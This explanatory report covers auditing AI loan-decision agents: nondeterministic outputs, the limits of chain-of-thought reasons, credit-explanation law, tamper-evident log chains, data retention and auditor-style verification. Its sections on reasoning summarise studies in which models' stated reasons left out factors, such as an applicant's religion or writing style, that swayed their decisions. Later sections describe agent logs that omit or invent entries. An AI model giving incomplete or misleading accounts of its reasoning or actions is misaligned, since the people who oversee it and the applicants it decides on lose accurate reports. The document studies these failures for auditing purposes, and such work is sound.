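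A model can give different results for the same input because computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the total. If a computer adds 0.1 to an enormous number and then subtracts the enormous number, it may get 0. If it subtracts the enormous number from itself first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. Running a model involves a great many additions, and their order depends partly on how many customers' requests the server processes together to save time. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can reverse the ranking of two almost equally likely tokens. A loan applicant's result could therefore depend on how busy the provider was when the agent handled the application.

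*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) finds that answers can change even when a server processes requests one at a time, if the server reuses stored work from an earlier request that began the same way. It also cites research in which benchmark scores moved by up to 16.6 points when only the serving software changed.

A hosted service can vary in ways its customers can't see. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) sent GPT-4.1 the letter "x" repeatedly for two weeks, and the probabilities it returned kept fluctuating. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), such fluctuations barely affect tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 but significantly affect those between 0.2 and 0.8. If "decline" has a probability of 0.99, they will hardly ever matter, but at 0.55 they might. Differences can also grow over long reasoning. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism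 in LLM Inference* found that small rounding differences in early tokens could lead reasoning models into different chains of thought.

Engineers can fix this by making the server add numbers in the same order however many requests it processes together. With Thinking Machines' version, all 1,000 Feynman answers were identical. The method is slower, though, and in a separate test it took 42 seconds to process a batch of requests that normally took 26. SGLang, an open-source serving program, has a similar optional mode. *LLM-42* (2026) proposes making only selected requests repeatable, such as those for safety audits, so that other users' requests aren't slowed down. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) instead examines training the model so that its choice between two almost equally likely tokens changes less often.

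Most of these fixes are available only to someone who runs the model. A lender that uses a hosted model depends on its provider. Even when the provider offers a seed, a number that determines the model's random choices, it may promise only a best effort to reproduce the same output. The lender can still run each case many times and report how often each answer occurs.

Even if the agent declined all 1,000 times, the reviewer still couldn't answer the applicant's question, because they would know that these inputs lead to a decline but not which of them mattered.

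### What the agent's reasons are worth

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, in text known as a chain of thought. Ren and colleagues put this reasoning at the bottom of their ranking of evidence, below tool logs, reruns and records from outside parties. They rank it below a rerun even though it seems to explain how the inputs led to the decision, which a rerun does not. Auditors likewise give the lowest rank to statements by a company's managers about their own business.

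*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews several early experiments in which models' explanations left out what had influenced their answers. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models example multiple-choice questions whose right answer was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern even when it led to a wrong answer, and their explanations never mentioned it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues added suggested answers to prompts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the suggestion about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

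Barez and colleagues argue that reasoning text explains a decision only if its logic is sound, its steps affect the conclusion, and it includes every important cause. The loan agent's sentence is logically sound, but the lender doesn't know whether it meets the other conditions.

The most relevant test used loan applications. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, gave seven models up to 2,500 invented applications to approve or reject. The method works like this:

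1. A language model reads some of the applications and suggests factors that might affect decisions, such as religion or writing style.
2. For each factor, it writes two versions of an application that are meant to differ only in that factor.
3. The model under test decides both versions and writes out its reasoning.
4. The researchers count the pairs with different decisions. Chance should produce about as many in each direction, so a clear imbalance suggests that the factor had an effect.
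5. They check whether the reasoning in those pairs cited the factor, and report factors that it cited in 30% of them or fewer.

On the loan task, each of the seven models had at least one unmentioned factor that influenced its decisions. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when the application mentioned a minority religion, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the pairs where the decision changed. In one such pair, the applicants had the same debt-to-income ratio. Each response made a sensible argument about debt when read alone, but one treated the ratio as an insurmountable problem and the other found that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed it.

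Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, favoured formally written applications by 3 to 4 points. The worry about the hypothetical applicant with clumsy English is therefore realistic.

The effects were small, and the two versions of an application may have differed in more than the intended factor. The researchers checked their method by instructing a model to favour certain applicants. The method detected 85% of the preferences the model was told to hide, and wrongly flagged none of those it stated openly. All the models date from 2025. Training a model to reason at length didn't obviously help, since a reasoning model and a related model without that training had the same number of unmentioned factors.

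Some researchers think tests like these make reasoning text look worse than it is. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites a finding by Zaman and Srivastava that a model may leave out an influential cue because it has limited room to write, so its account could be incomplete without being false. Barez and colleagues acknowledge this point but consider any notable degree of unfaithfulness a danger. The distinction between incomplete and false accounts matters little to a lender, because an account that leaves out the deciding factor misinforms the applicant either way.

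A stronger defence is that models sometimes need their reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning text tends to be faithful when the model can't do the task without it, but also that models may keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also finds that the difficulty of a task affects how much the text matters. Comparing 42% with 40% is easy, so the loan agent's explanation may have had nothing to do with its answer. A complicated case with several incomes and conflicting documents might produce more informative reasoning.

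Reruns may help identify the agent's least trustworthy accounts of its reasoning. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found that models tended to be less certain of answers that were less faithful to the reasoning before them, although faithfulness had no consistent link with correctness. If this holds for loan agents, lenders should be most careful about quoting an agent's reasons when reruns of a case give different decisions.

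Stated reasons are most useful as leads. If the reasoning includes a remark that an applicant's name sounds foreign, the lender should investigate at once. But the remark doesn't prove that the name affected the decision. In loan cases, Grok 4.1 Fast often mentioned such details only to call them irrelevant. The absence of such a remark is very weak evidence that the name played no part.

### Reasoning the lender never receives

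The reasoning text in the record may not be the model's own. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting gives customers the raw chain of thought from the company's models. Customers can get a summary written by a different model, but the newer models omit it unless the customer asks for it. On several models, a request to write the internal reasoning into the answer may be refused.

Each response contains the full reasoning in encrypted form, which the customer's software can send back so that the model can continue where it left off. The lender can store this block but can't read it. Only the model that produced it and certain others can use it, and blocks from several recent models work only in the account that created them or one linked to it. Listing such a block in a retention schedule as "the agent's reasoning" would be a mistake.

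A lender that wants summaries of the model's reasoning has to switch them on before the decision. The record should label each one as a summary and include the number of output tokens billed. Anthropic charges for the full reasoning, so a large gap between the billed tokens and the visible text shows that the lender received only a small part of it.

### What the law asks for

The law asks for less than a full account of the model's workings. For a declined loan, three rules matter most.

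US Regulation B requires a creditor to give specific, principal reasons for declining an application, or to tell the applicant how to request them. A creditor may not simply cite its "internal standards or policies", so "declined under policy C-12" would not comply. According to the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the "factors actually considered or scored", but the creditor needn't explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The regulation's sample form includes the reason "excessive obligations in relation to income", which fits the March decline.

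The word "actually" is the difficult part. If the agent declined because of the applicant's English, the sample reason would be false even though the ratio was too high. A lender that copies the agent's stated reason into the notice without testing the agent relies on the kind of evidence that Arcuschin and colleagues found inadequate.

In the EU, Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that software makes alone and that affect them significantly. D-0417 records no human approval or review before the letter went out, so an EU lender would have to assume that the article applies.

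The EU's Court of Justice explained this right in case C-203/22 on 27 February 2025, eleven days before the March decision. A mobile phone operator had refused someone a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the person was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. A company that wants to protect trade secrets must submit the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

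By this standard, sending the applicant the agent's full trace would be a poor answer, and so would sending them the model's weights.

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to clear and meaningful explanations of "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure" and of the main elements of the decision. Deployers of high-risk systems must provide these explanations, but only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Article 86 will probably matter most when a person makes the final decision based on an agent's output, since the GDPR article may not cover that case. Article 86 did not apply in March 2025. Lenders should be ready for it by 2 December 2027 at the latest, when the Act's high-risk rules start for credit.

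| Rule | What the applicant should learn | Parts of D-0417 that help |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation B | The principal reasons, based on factors actually considered | Facts used, rule, context of both model calls |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | How the lender used their data to reach this result | Facts and their sources, steps, policy text |
| AI Act, Article 86 | What the system did, and the main elements of the decision | Steps, people, action, facts, rule |

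The agent's own account is missing from the last column because none of these rules requires the lender to quote it.

### Answering the applicant from the record

Using the record, the lender could write:

> Our automated system declined your application on 10 March 2025. No member of staff reviewed the decision before we wrote to you. The system compared the monthly debt payments you gave in your application, 1,260, with your income after tax for February 2025, which was 3,000 according to our income data service. Your payments came to 42% of your income, and our policy at the time required us to decline applications above 40%. With the same income, payments of 1,200 or less would have been within the limit. We will look at your application again if you tell us that the income or debt payment figure is wrong.

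The lender can support every sentence in the letter without rerunning the agent or relying on its stated reasons. The applicant also learns how different data would have changed the result, as the court suggested. The letter says that payments of 1,200 would have been "within the limit", which is a fact about the policy, but it doesn't say that the agent would have approved the loan.

To support the claim that the ratio was the actual reason, the lender needs evidence about the agent's general behaviour. The test cases the lender stored for configuration 31 can provide some. If the agent declined every application above 40% and approved similar ones just below, the ratio very probably affected decisions as the policy required. The lender could strengthen this evidence by running pairs of applications that differ only in the debt figure, as long as it did so before the provider retired the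 model.

Putting the ceiling in code would remove the doubt. If a program declines the application before the model sees it, the lender can find the cause by reading the program.

An applicant who alleges discrimination needs more than the letter. The record can confirm that the ratio was above the ceiling and that the policy required a decline, which is a strong answer in this case, but it can't show that the agent treats people alike when the policy leaves it a choice. Rerunning the application once with a different name wouldn't show that either, because a changed answer could be chance. Detecting an effect of a few percentage points takes hundreds or thousands of paired applications, so the lender should run these tests on each configuration before it goes live and keep the results with the manifest.

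Sometimes the record, the reruns and the stated reasons together don't establish why the agent decided as it did. In the variation where C-12 exempts applicants with "substantial savings", this applicant has 9,000, and the agent wrote that 9,000 was not substantial. Suppose the lender ran the case 30 more times in April 2025 with frozen answers, and the agent declined 21 times and approved nine. The stated reason might describe the March run accurately, but another run could have produced the opposite reason with equal confidence.

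More research into why the model decided as it did won't help this applicant. The lender can truthfully say that the ratio was above the ceiling, that the system had to judge whether an exception for savings applied, and that the policy didn't define the term. The lender should then have a person decide whether 9,000 is enough and write down why.

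## Storing records safely and lawfully for years

The lender can use record D-0417 to answer the applicant only if the record still exists unaltered. Under the American retention calculation, the lender must keep it until 10 September 2030. Before then, an employee may have a reason to change it, the software that reads it may go out of use, and the applicant may ask the lender to erase it.

### How a chain reveals later edits

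Suppose an employee learns in December 2026 that the ceiling should have been 43%, so the decline at 42% was wrong. Changing the stored income from 3,000 to 2,900 would raise the ratio to 43.4% and make the decline look right.

In a *hash chain*, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. A chain for D-0417 might start like this, with invented and shortened hashes:

```
ENTRY  CONTENT                          PREVIOUS   OWN HASH
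1      income tool: net_income = 3000   none       4b1c...
2      decision: decline                4b1c...    a97e...
3      notice: decline letter sent      a97e...    60d2...
```

If the employee changes only the income, entry 1 gets a new hash, c35f..., but entry 2 still contains 4b1c.... Anyone who recalculates the hashes will find the mismatch. An employee who can edit the whole file can repair it, though, by updating every later entry:

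```
ENTRY  CONTENT                          PREVIOUS   OWN HASH
1      income tool: net_income = 2900   none       c35f...
2      decision: decline                c35f...    18da...
3      notice: decline letter sent      18da...    f72b...
```

The rewritten chain is consistent, so the lender also needs a *checkpoint*. On the evening of 10 March 2025, the lender sends the last hash, 60d2..., to someone outside its control, such as its auditor. The rewritten chain ends in f72b..., so it can't be the chain that existed that evening. Neither the chain nor the checkpoint reveals an event that nobody recorded.

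Checkpoints also miss any edit made before the hash is sent out, so hourly checkpoints are better than daily ones. A failed checkpoint doesn't show which entry changed. *Agent Audit Trail*, Sharif's draft log format described earlier, suggests keeping a second copy that accepts new entries but no edits. A compliance team or an outside auditor would run this copy and compare it with the working copy every hour or day.

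Each of Sharif's chains covers one run of an agent, so a lender that makes 1,000 decisions a day would have 1,000 chains to protect. He estimates that getting an outside timestamp takes 50 to 200 milliseconds per record and recommends requesting timestamps in batches. The lender can do this with a *hash tree*. The software hashes every record, hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats until one hash is left. The lender sends out only that hash to be timestamped. To prove later that D-0417 was among the 1,000 records, it needs the record and about ten other hashes.

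Trees also handle deletion better. Deleting one item from a tree doesn't affect the proof for the others, as Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch (2007) point out in *Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)*, a proposed internet standard also known as RFC 4998.

### Renewing timestamps before they fail

A timestamp from an outside authority is a statement that a hash existed at a certain time. The authority signs it with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Anyone who later works out the private key can forge timestamps, including ones with past dates. After that, a timestamp dated 2025 is weak evidence on its own, because someone could have forged it years later.

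The remedy is to renew timestamps while the old method is still sound. Gondrom and colleagues describe two procedures.

**Timestamp renewal** means obtaining a new timestamp that covers the old one. The lender does this when the signature method is weakening or the authority's certificate is about to expire. A forger who obtains the old key in 2030 can produce a statement dated 2025, but not a sound timestamp from 2027 that covers it. The lender can renew years of checkpoints together because renewal doesn't require opening the records.

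**Hash-tree renewal** is for when the hash method itself is weakening, so that someone might construct a different record with the same hash. The lender has to reread every record, hash it with a stronger method, and timestamp the new hash together with the old timestamps. It can't do this for a record whose content it has deleted.

In either case, the lender must also save the certificates and other data needed to check the old signatures. Existing software supports both procedures, such as *Class ERSEvidenceRecord* in Bouncy Castle, an open-source cryptography library.

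### What signature advice stands in December 2026

Many signatures use RSA, which relies on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its two prime factors. On 19 September 2026 an Anthropic researcher factored an 896-bit challenge number with Claude and published the factors on his own page (Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*). Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, reports that this was the second record in 16 days but considers 2048-bit RSA still out of reach for ordinary computers. The unofficial monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) estimates that a 2048-bit number is about 35 billion times as hard to factor.

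1024-bit RSA keys should no longer be relied on. *Entries Tagged "RSA"* (Schneier, 2026) describes an attack that forged 1024-bit signatures without finding the key, using 1,380 core-years of computing. It works only on signatures that lack padding, the extra formatting that normal software adds. *Google DeepMind’s AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that AI agents have since found ways to forge such signatures and factor the keys with less computing. Gondrom and colleagues had already given 2008 as the expiry date for 1024-bit RSA in an example of the dates an archive might record.

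Longer keys became a less certain protection in December, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. According to Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, the US National Security Agency did not specify which systems are affected, so a lender can't tell whether its own signatures are among them.

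The best current advice for a lender comes from the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) responds to a separate result, a quantum attack on the kind of mathematics behind some of NIST's post-quantum standards, including the signature standard ML-DSA. Against the standards themselves, the attack needs vastly more computation than earlier ones, which were already far beyond practical reach. CIRG expects it to improve but recommends continuing the move to the new standards. It advises users to:

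- choose the highest security level that each application can support;
- combine methods that rest on different mathematics;
- design systems so that they can replace any one method quickly.

For signatures, a lender could pair ML-DSA with SLH-DSA, a NIST standard based on hash functions.

The NSA's call for speed is aimed at national security systems, ahead of a deadline on 1 January. But Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concludes that readiness depends on being able to swap algorithms, and this applies to lenders too. Sharif's format handles this poorly because it specifies one signature method, ECDSA P-256, which is not post-quantum, and has no field for naming another.

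*Is RSA broken?* reports that NIST will deprecate 2048-bit RSA in 2030 and disallow it in 2035. The lender shouldn't wait that long to renew its timestamps. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, and the lender could sensibly renew by then. Copies of each checkpoint kept on file by an auditor are a useful backup because they don't depend on a signature.

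### Converting old files

A record that passes every check may still be in a format that no current software can open. Converting it can introduce mistakes. If the lender's old system wrote the decision date as 10/03/2025 and the new one reads the month first, the new system will date D-0417 to 3 October 2025 instead of 10 March. Version 4 of C-12 was in force by October, so the reviewer would again find a breach that never happened.

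The lender should keep the original file next to the converted one. Only the original matches the hash in the chain, and it lets a reader resolve any doubt about the copy. The conversion also needs its own entry:

```
CONVERSION    D-0417, 15 February 2027
From          record format 2, hash 5d20...  (kept)
To            record format 3, hash b8e4...
Software      converter 1.3
Changed       dates now written in full: "10 March 2025"
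Lost          nothing
Checked       every field, by comparison with the original
```

The "lost" line matters most for formats that hold less information. Sharif allows CSV exports for people who want to read a log in a spreadsheet, but warns that the exports may drop optional fields and forbids using them as the authoritative record.

Records in his own format don't include the version of the draft they follow, which could confuse a future reader. The August 2026 version made a new field mandatory, so a reader can guess the version from whether that field is there, but this will stop working if a third version keeps the field. The format isn't settled, and a separate IETF draft proposes another architecture for auditing agents. Each stored record should therefore include its format and version, as D-0417 does.

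### Four ways to hold personal data

The full context of a loan decision can contain much more about an applicant than the decision required. A photographed payslip might show a bank account number and union dues, and a letter might mention a partner's illness.

The GDPR allows an organisation to hold only the personal data it needs for its purpose, and only for as long as it needs them. People can ask an organisation to erase their data, but it can refuse in some cases, including when the law requires it to keep the data or when it needs them for legal claims. An EU lender could probably refuse to erase the income of 3,000 while the applicant can still sue, but it would find it harder to justify keeping the union dues.

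The lender has four main options for each part of the context:

| Form | What a reviewer can learn about the income | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full content | The figure, its source and everything around it | Exposes the most data if someone steals it |
| Redacted content | The figure, if the lender kept it | The lender may remove something that later matters |
| Encrypted content with a destroyable key | Everything, until the lender destroys the key | An accidental loss of the key destroys the evidence |
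| Hash alone | Whether an exact copy from elsewhere is genuine | Can't explain anything, and may be guessable |

To use redaction as a compromise, the lender has to decide early what matters. If the applicant later claims that the agent penalised clumsy English, the wording of the letter is the evidence. A redacted file that contains only "income 3,000, debts 1,260" makes the decision appear to depend only on those figures.

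Encryption lets the lender postpone that choice. It encrypts the context of each application with a separate key and stores the keys elsewhere. When the retention period ends, the lender destroys the key, which makes every copy of the file unreadable at once, including those in backups and write-once storage. If applications shared a key, destroying it would make the evidence for other applicants unreadable too.

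Gondrom and colleagues identify two problems with timestamping encrypted files. The timestamp covers the encrypted version, so the lender can't move to a stronger encryption method without losing the proof. A different key might also decrypt the same file into different text, so the lender must be able to show that the file has only one possible original. Even after the key is gone, somebody who breaks the encryption can read the file, so the lender should also delete the encrypted files wherever it can.

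### What a hash can and cannot recover

If D-0417 contained only a hash of the income tool's response (91ce...), the reviewer could use it to verify a surviving copy of the response, but not to find out what a missing response contained. The copy would also have to be exact. The income service's stored response would match the hash, but the applicant's payslip would not, even though it also shows 3,000.

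The reviewer could quickly try every plausible income, which is the weakness already noted in Sharif's hashes. Schema 6 gives the format of the response, so a program only has to fill in each whole number up to 20,000. In Sharif's benchmarks, putting a record into standard form and hashing it takes about 0.11 milliseconds, so 20,000 attempts would take just over two seconds.

Anyone who stole the log could do the same, so the hash barely protects the applicant. The lender can prevent this by adding a long random number to the response before hashing it, storing that number with the response, and deleting both together. Once both are deleted, neither a thief nor a reviewer can recover the response by guessing.

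The latest version of Sharif's draft, dated 19 August 2026, keeps the hash-only approach of the first version and adds a *content fingerprint*. The software creates this fingerprint by hashing everything in an entry, including the agent's reasoning, before it redacts anything. The draft recommends that a lender who erases an entry keep its fingerprint to prove that the content existed.

The fingerprint can also reveal personal data through guessing, since a former employee who knows everything else in the entry could find the income by trying different values. The draft is also inconsistent about whether hashes count as personal data. It requires organisations to identify records that contain personal data "even in hashed form", yet it describes an erased entry as free of personal data even though the fingerprint may remain.

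For a lender, the draft's chain is more useful than its advice on content or retention. The draft recommends keeping the records of high-risk systems for at least 12 months. If the lender had kept records only that long, it could have deleted D-0417 almost nine months before the complaint. The draft's legal references also need checking, because it attributes the AI Act's six-month minimum to Article 12 instead of Articles 19 and 26.

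### Marking a deletion

A reader who finds a blank may assume that nothing happened. Four short labels prevent most such mistakes:

| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | The lender knows that nothing happened | No review before the letter went out |
| Not recorded | Something may have happened, but the software didn't capture it | The recorder was down for an hour |
| Deleted | The lender had the item and removed it | The income response, after its period ended |
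| Withheld | The item exists, but this reader may not see it | A bank account number in the auditor's copy |

In Sharif's draft, a *tombstone* replaces a deleted entry. It keeps the entry's number, time and link to the previous entry, and adds the deletion date, the reason and the original type of action. The next entry in the chain still contains the hash of the original, so the tombstone stores that hash too, which lets checking software accept the break.

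The design has two flaws that a lender should correct. First, it sets the outcome in every tombstone to "success", whatever the original outcome was. If the lender deletes the record of a refused request, a later search for refusals will miss it, and a count of successes will include it. Second, the tombstone keeps the original signature, which nobody can check once the content is gone and which never covered the reason for deletion. An employee who wanted to hide an entry could replace it with a tombstone, copy the hash from the next entry and give an erasure request as the reason.

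The lender should therefore write each deletion as a new entry at the end of the current chain, where the next checkpoint will cover it:

```
DELETION      10 September 2030
Item          D-0417, income tool response and full context
Outcome       of the original: decline (unchanged)
Reason        retention period ended; no hold in force
Method        key destroyed, files deleted
Approved by   records manager
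Other copies  backups expire 10 October 2030;
              model provider confirmed deletion in 2025
```

A simpler option is to keep personal data out of the chain and store only hashes of the encrypted files there. The lender can then delete a file without breaking the chain. If the lender also deletes the encryption key, nobody can use the remaining hashes to test guesses about the applicant's income.

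### Copies held by others, and legal holds

The model provider also receives the context, and so may the companies that run the lender's monitoring software. Each deletes its copies on its own schedule. The provider's history may be gone by the time a complaint arrives, so the lender should save its own copy at the time of each call. When the lender erases a record, the other companies' copies remain. The lender therefore needs a list of which company holds which records, and contracts that require each company to delete its copies on request and confirm the deletion. Even then, a court may order a company to keep its copies, as happened to OpenAI in 2025.

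The legal hold on D-0417, which began with the complaint on 1 December 2026, must stop the destruction of the encryption key as well as the deletion of files, because nobody can open the files without the key. Besides the shared items, the hold must cover copies held by vendors and any backups that contain the only copy of something.

The hold entry should state the hold's scope, the reason for it and who can lift it. Without a named person, holds tend to become permanent, and an EU lender would then have trouble justifying the data it keeps. When the hold ends, the original deletion dates apply again. If they have already passed, the lender should delete the material and record that the hold caused the delay.

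### A tiered scheme

Different parts of a record can follow different schedules. The dates below are for D-0417 under the American calculation and assume that no hold is in force. The 90-day period is an example and is not set by law.

| Material | Form | Who can read it | Delete on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed connections and formatting calls that had no effect on the result | Full | Developers | 8 June 2025, after 90 days |
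| Core record: facts used, rule, outcome, people, notice | Full, without the rest of the context | Complaints staff and auditors | 10 September 2030 |
| Full context and trace | Encrypted, one key per application | Named reviewers, for a stated reason | 10 September 2030, by destroying the key and the files |
| Policy, prompt, schemas, manifests and definitions | Full | Anyone who reviews decisions | When the last decision that used them expires: 30 November 2030 for version 3 of C-12 |
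| Chain, checkpoints, timestamps and deletion entries | Hashes and labels, no case content | Auditors | After every record they cover has gone, plus a margin for late questions |

Most reviews will need only the core record and the shared items. The reviewer in the loan case could have answered the applicant's complaint without opening the encrypted context, but an allegation of discrimination would be a good reason to open it.

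The software should create the core record and the encrypted context at the same moment, from the same run. If staff write the core record later, they may leave out details that seemed unimportant. An EU lender could use the same tiers with its own dates, but it would need a specific reason to keep the full context for five years. It might have to destroy the key much sooner for undisputed applications.

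## Testing the records as an auditor would

The tiered scheme lets the lender prove that D-0417 is unaltered and keep it until September 2030. The lender still doesn't know whether someone outside the credit team could use the record, because nobody outside the team has tried. An auditor will try, and will probably start with a statement the lender has made about its agent before looking at any log.

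### Fixing the claim first

A lender might tell a regulator, "Our agent follows our credit policy." An auditor who opens the log with only that claim in mind can find entries that agree with it in almost any set of records. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, by Zhao and colleagues, therefore has the auditor settle the claim's policy, scope, records and decision rule before reading any record. The idea comes from professional assurance, where practitioners accept a job only after asking whether the criteria are suitable and whether they can obtain the evidence.

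For the lender's statement, the four elements might look like this:

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | C-12, version 3: decline if monthly debt payments exceed 40% of monthly income after tax |
| Actions and period | Every loan that the agent approved from 1 to 31 March 2025 and the lender paid out |
| Records and writers | Decision records (agent's software); debts (applicant, on the form); income figures (income service's own request log); payouts (lender's bank) |
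| Decision rule | One loan with a ratio above 40% contradicts the claim. The claim has support if every payout matches a decision record and every ratio, recalculated from the income service's log, is 40% or lower. Otherwise the auditor can't decide. |

This claim is much narrower than the lender's statement. It leaves out declined applications, so it would not help the applicant who complained. That case needs a separate claim, for example that every application the agent declined under C-12 in March 2025 had a ratio above 40%.

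### Three verdicts and five states of evidence

The verdict on such a claim can be one of three:

- **Supported:** evidence shows that the records cover every action in scope, and each action complied.
- **Contradicted:** the records establish at least one genuine action in scope that broke the policy.
- **Undecidable:** the records establish neither, and the auditor names what is missing.

Zhao and colleagues illustrate these with a case they invented for teaching, without running an agent. A firm uses an agent to summarise documents and email them, and the firm states that "a person approves every external email". The auditable version of this statement covers every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026, and requires each to meet version 3 of policy P-7. P-7 requires a signed-in person to approve the recipient and the exact attachment before the email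 goes out. The approval is a *grant*, a permission that the firm's authorization server issues and logs.

Three systems write the records. The agent keeps its own log, and the authorization server logs the grants. The mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, logs deliveries and each attachment's hash.

| State | What the auditor has | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| A | Only the agent's configuration, which includes an approval step | The claim is undecidable, because a configuration can't show which emails went out |
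| B | One email on which all three logs agree | This email complied |
| C | An email to a press address, confirmed only in the agent's chat window; the grant log is complete and has no grant for it | The claim is contradicted |
| D | An email with no grant in the agent's log; the firm lost the server's log for that hour in a storage migration | Undecidable for this email |
| E | An agent log with valid signatures and an intact hash chain, which lists three emails where the gateway logged four | Undecidable for the fourth email |

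In state B, the server logged the approval at 10:02:11, and the gateway logged the delivery four seconds later, with the same recipient and attachment. The evidence for this email is about as strong as it can be, but the claim covers the whole month, so the auditor still has to match each of the other deliveries to an approval.

The press email and the email from the lost hour both lack a grant, but they lead to different findings. A missing grant proves a violation only if the grant log is complete for the period in which someone could have issued it. For the lost hour, the grant may have existed and disappeared with the log, so the auditor should report a record-keeping failure rather than a violation. The press email did violate P-7, because a click in the agent's own window is not the approval that P-7 requires. But somebody clicked "confirm" under a user's account, so that person may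 well have intended to send the email.

The agent may have sent the fourth email in state E by a route it doesn't log, its log may have dropped the entry, or a person using the same account may have sent the email. The firm can avoid this uncertainty in future by having the gateway record which program sent each email.

### Why one exception is enough

A single email contradicted the claim about March, but even a log full of compliant emails could not support it, because the agent could have left others out. Suppose the agent sent two emails, both with grants, and logged both. If it had also sent a third without a grant and not logged it, the agent's log would be identical but the claim would be false. Signatures and hash chains can't expose an email that the agent never logged, but the gateway's log can, because it would list three deliveries instead of two.

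Supporting the claim therefore requires a record that the audited party doesn't write and that would reveal any action missing from its own records. For the lender's approvals, this can be the bank's list of payouts. If the bank paid out 412 loans in March and the lender has 411 approval records, the claim lacks support, even if all 411 loans comply. Declines involve no payout, but the letter service keeps its own list of the notices it sent. For applications that lapsed without a letter, the lender can use the list of submissions kept by whoever hosts its application form.

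The auditor should compare the payouts with the decision records in both directions. A payout without a decision record points to a missing record, while an approval record without a payout may describe a loan that was never made. Financial auditors make the same distinction between *completeness* (every event is in the books) and *occurrence* (every event in the books took place).

If a manager must approve large loans but only the agent's software logs the approval, the log could look the same whether or not the manager saw the case. The lender should have a separate system record the manager's approval, along with the loan amount and the borrower.

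Zhao and colleagues prove these points within a simplified model, which assumes that independent writers are always accurate and that the audited party may leave actions out but never invents them. They haven't tested the method on a real agent. They caution that an independent record is necessary but may not be sufficient, since it can't support the claim if an action can bypass it.

### Logs that the agent's software writes about itself

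Agent software can also record things that never happened. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the log of Aider, a coding assistant, and then made the software write false entries as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain flagged none of the 28 faults, because the software calculated the hashes from entries that were already false. A log kept outside the agent's software flagged all 28.

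One part of the outside log records every message between the agent's software and the model, and the other records the programs the software starts and the files it changes. A program then compares the log with the agent's record. It flags items that appear only in the log as omissions, and items that appear only in the agent's record as additions or alterations.

This test was easy because the researchers knew where the 28 faults were. For a harder one, they fixed the comparison rules before collecting any records, ran three coding agents with GPT-5.5, and altered copies of the results. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations, and its check for additions flagged none of the 84 clean records. On an earlier set, it found 109 of 115 alterations, but the rules were less reliable. With only the exceptions chosen in advance, it wrongly flagged 37 of 115 clean records. That number fell to one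 after the researchers added exceptions based on what they had read.

The comparison also revealed a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used program for running coding agents, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several in one reply, the program rejected the reply and prompted the model for a single call, but saved neither the reply nor the rejection. It left replies out of the log for this or a similar reason in 19 of 28 runs, and all 19 logs looked complete. If a loan agent's software did this, the agent could request data it shouldn't, and the lender would see only the acceptable request that followed.

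Careful reading is a poor substitute for an independent record. Dai and colleagues gave 115 pairs of clean and altered records to people and to three AI models:

| Reader | Altered records flagged | Clean records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |

In 74% to 91% of runs with the unaltered records, the same three models correctly named the software fault that the agent had been working on. A reader can therefore understand a case well from its record and still miss that someone has changed the record.

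A log of messages to and from the model can also miss changes made to data before it reaches the model. In a further 14 runs, the researchers changed any failed test results to "passed" before either the model or the agent's record received them, so the message log contained the same false result as the agent's record. The log of programs revealed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide, because it had stored the test program's own failure code. The lender could have the same problem if a program between the income tool and the agent changed 3,000 to 4,000. The agent's record and the message log would both contain 4,000, and only the income service's own log would still contain 3,000.

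The experiments covered coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so they don't show how often a loan agent's log is wrong. Whoever runs the outside log could also rewrite it, so a log kept by the lender's infrastructure team can catch faults in the agent's software but won't protect an applicant from a dishonest lender. The model provider's copies offer some protection, and they matched the outside log exactly for the 708 model calls in the GPT-5.5 runs. But a provider may delete its copies long before a complaint, so the lender should include the outside log in the hashes it regularly sends to its auditor.

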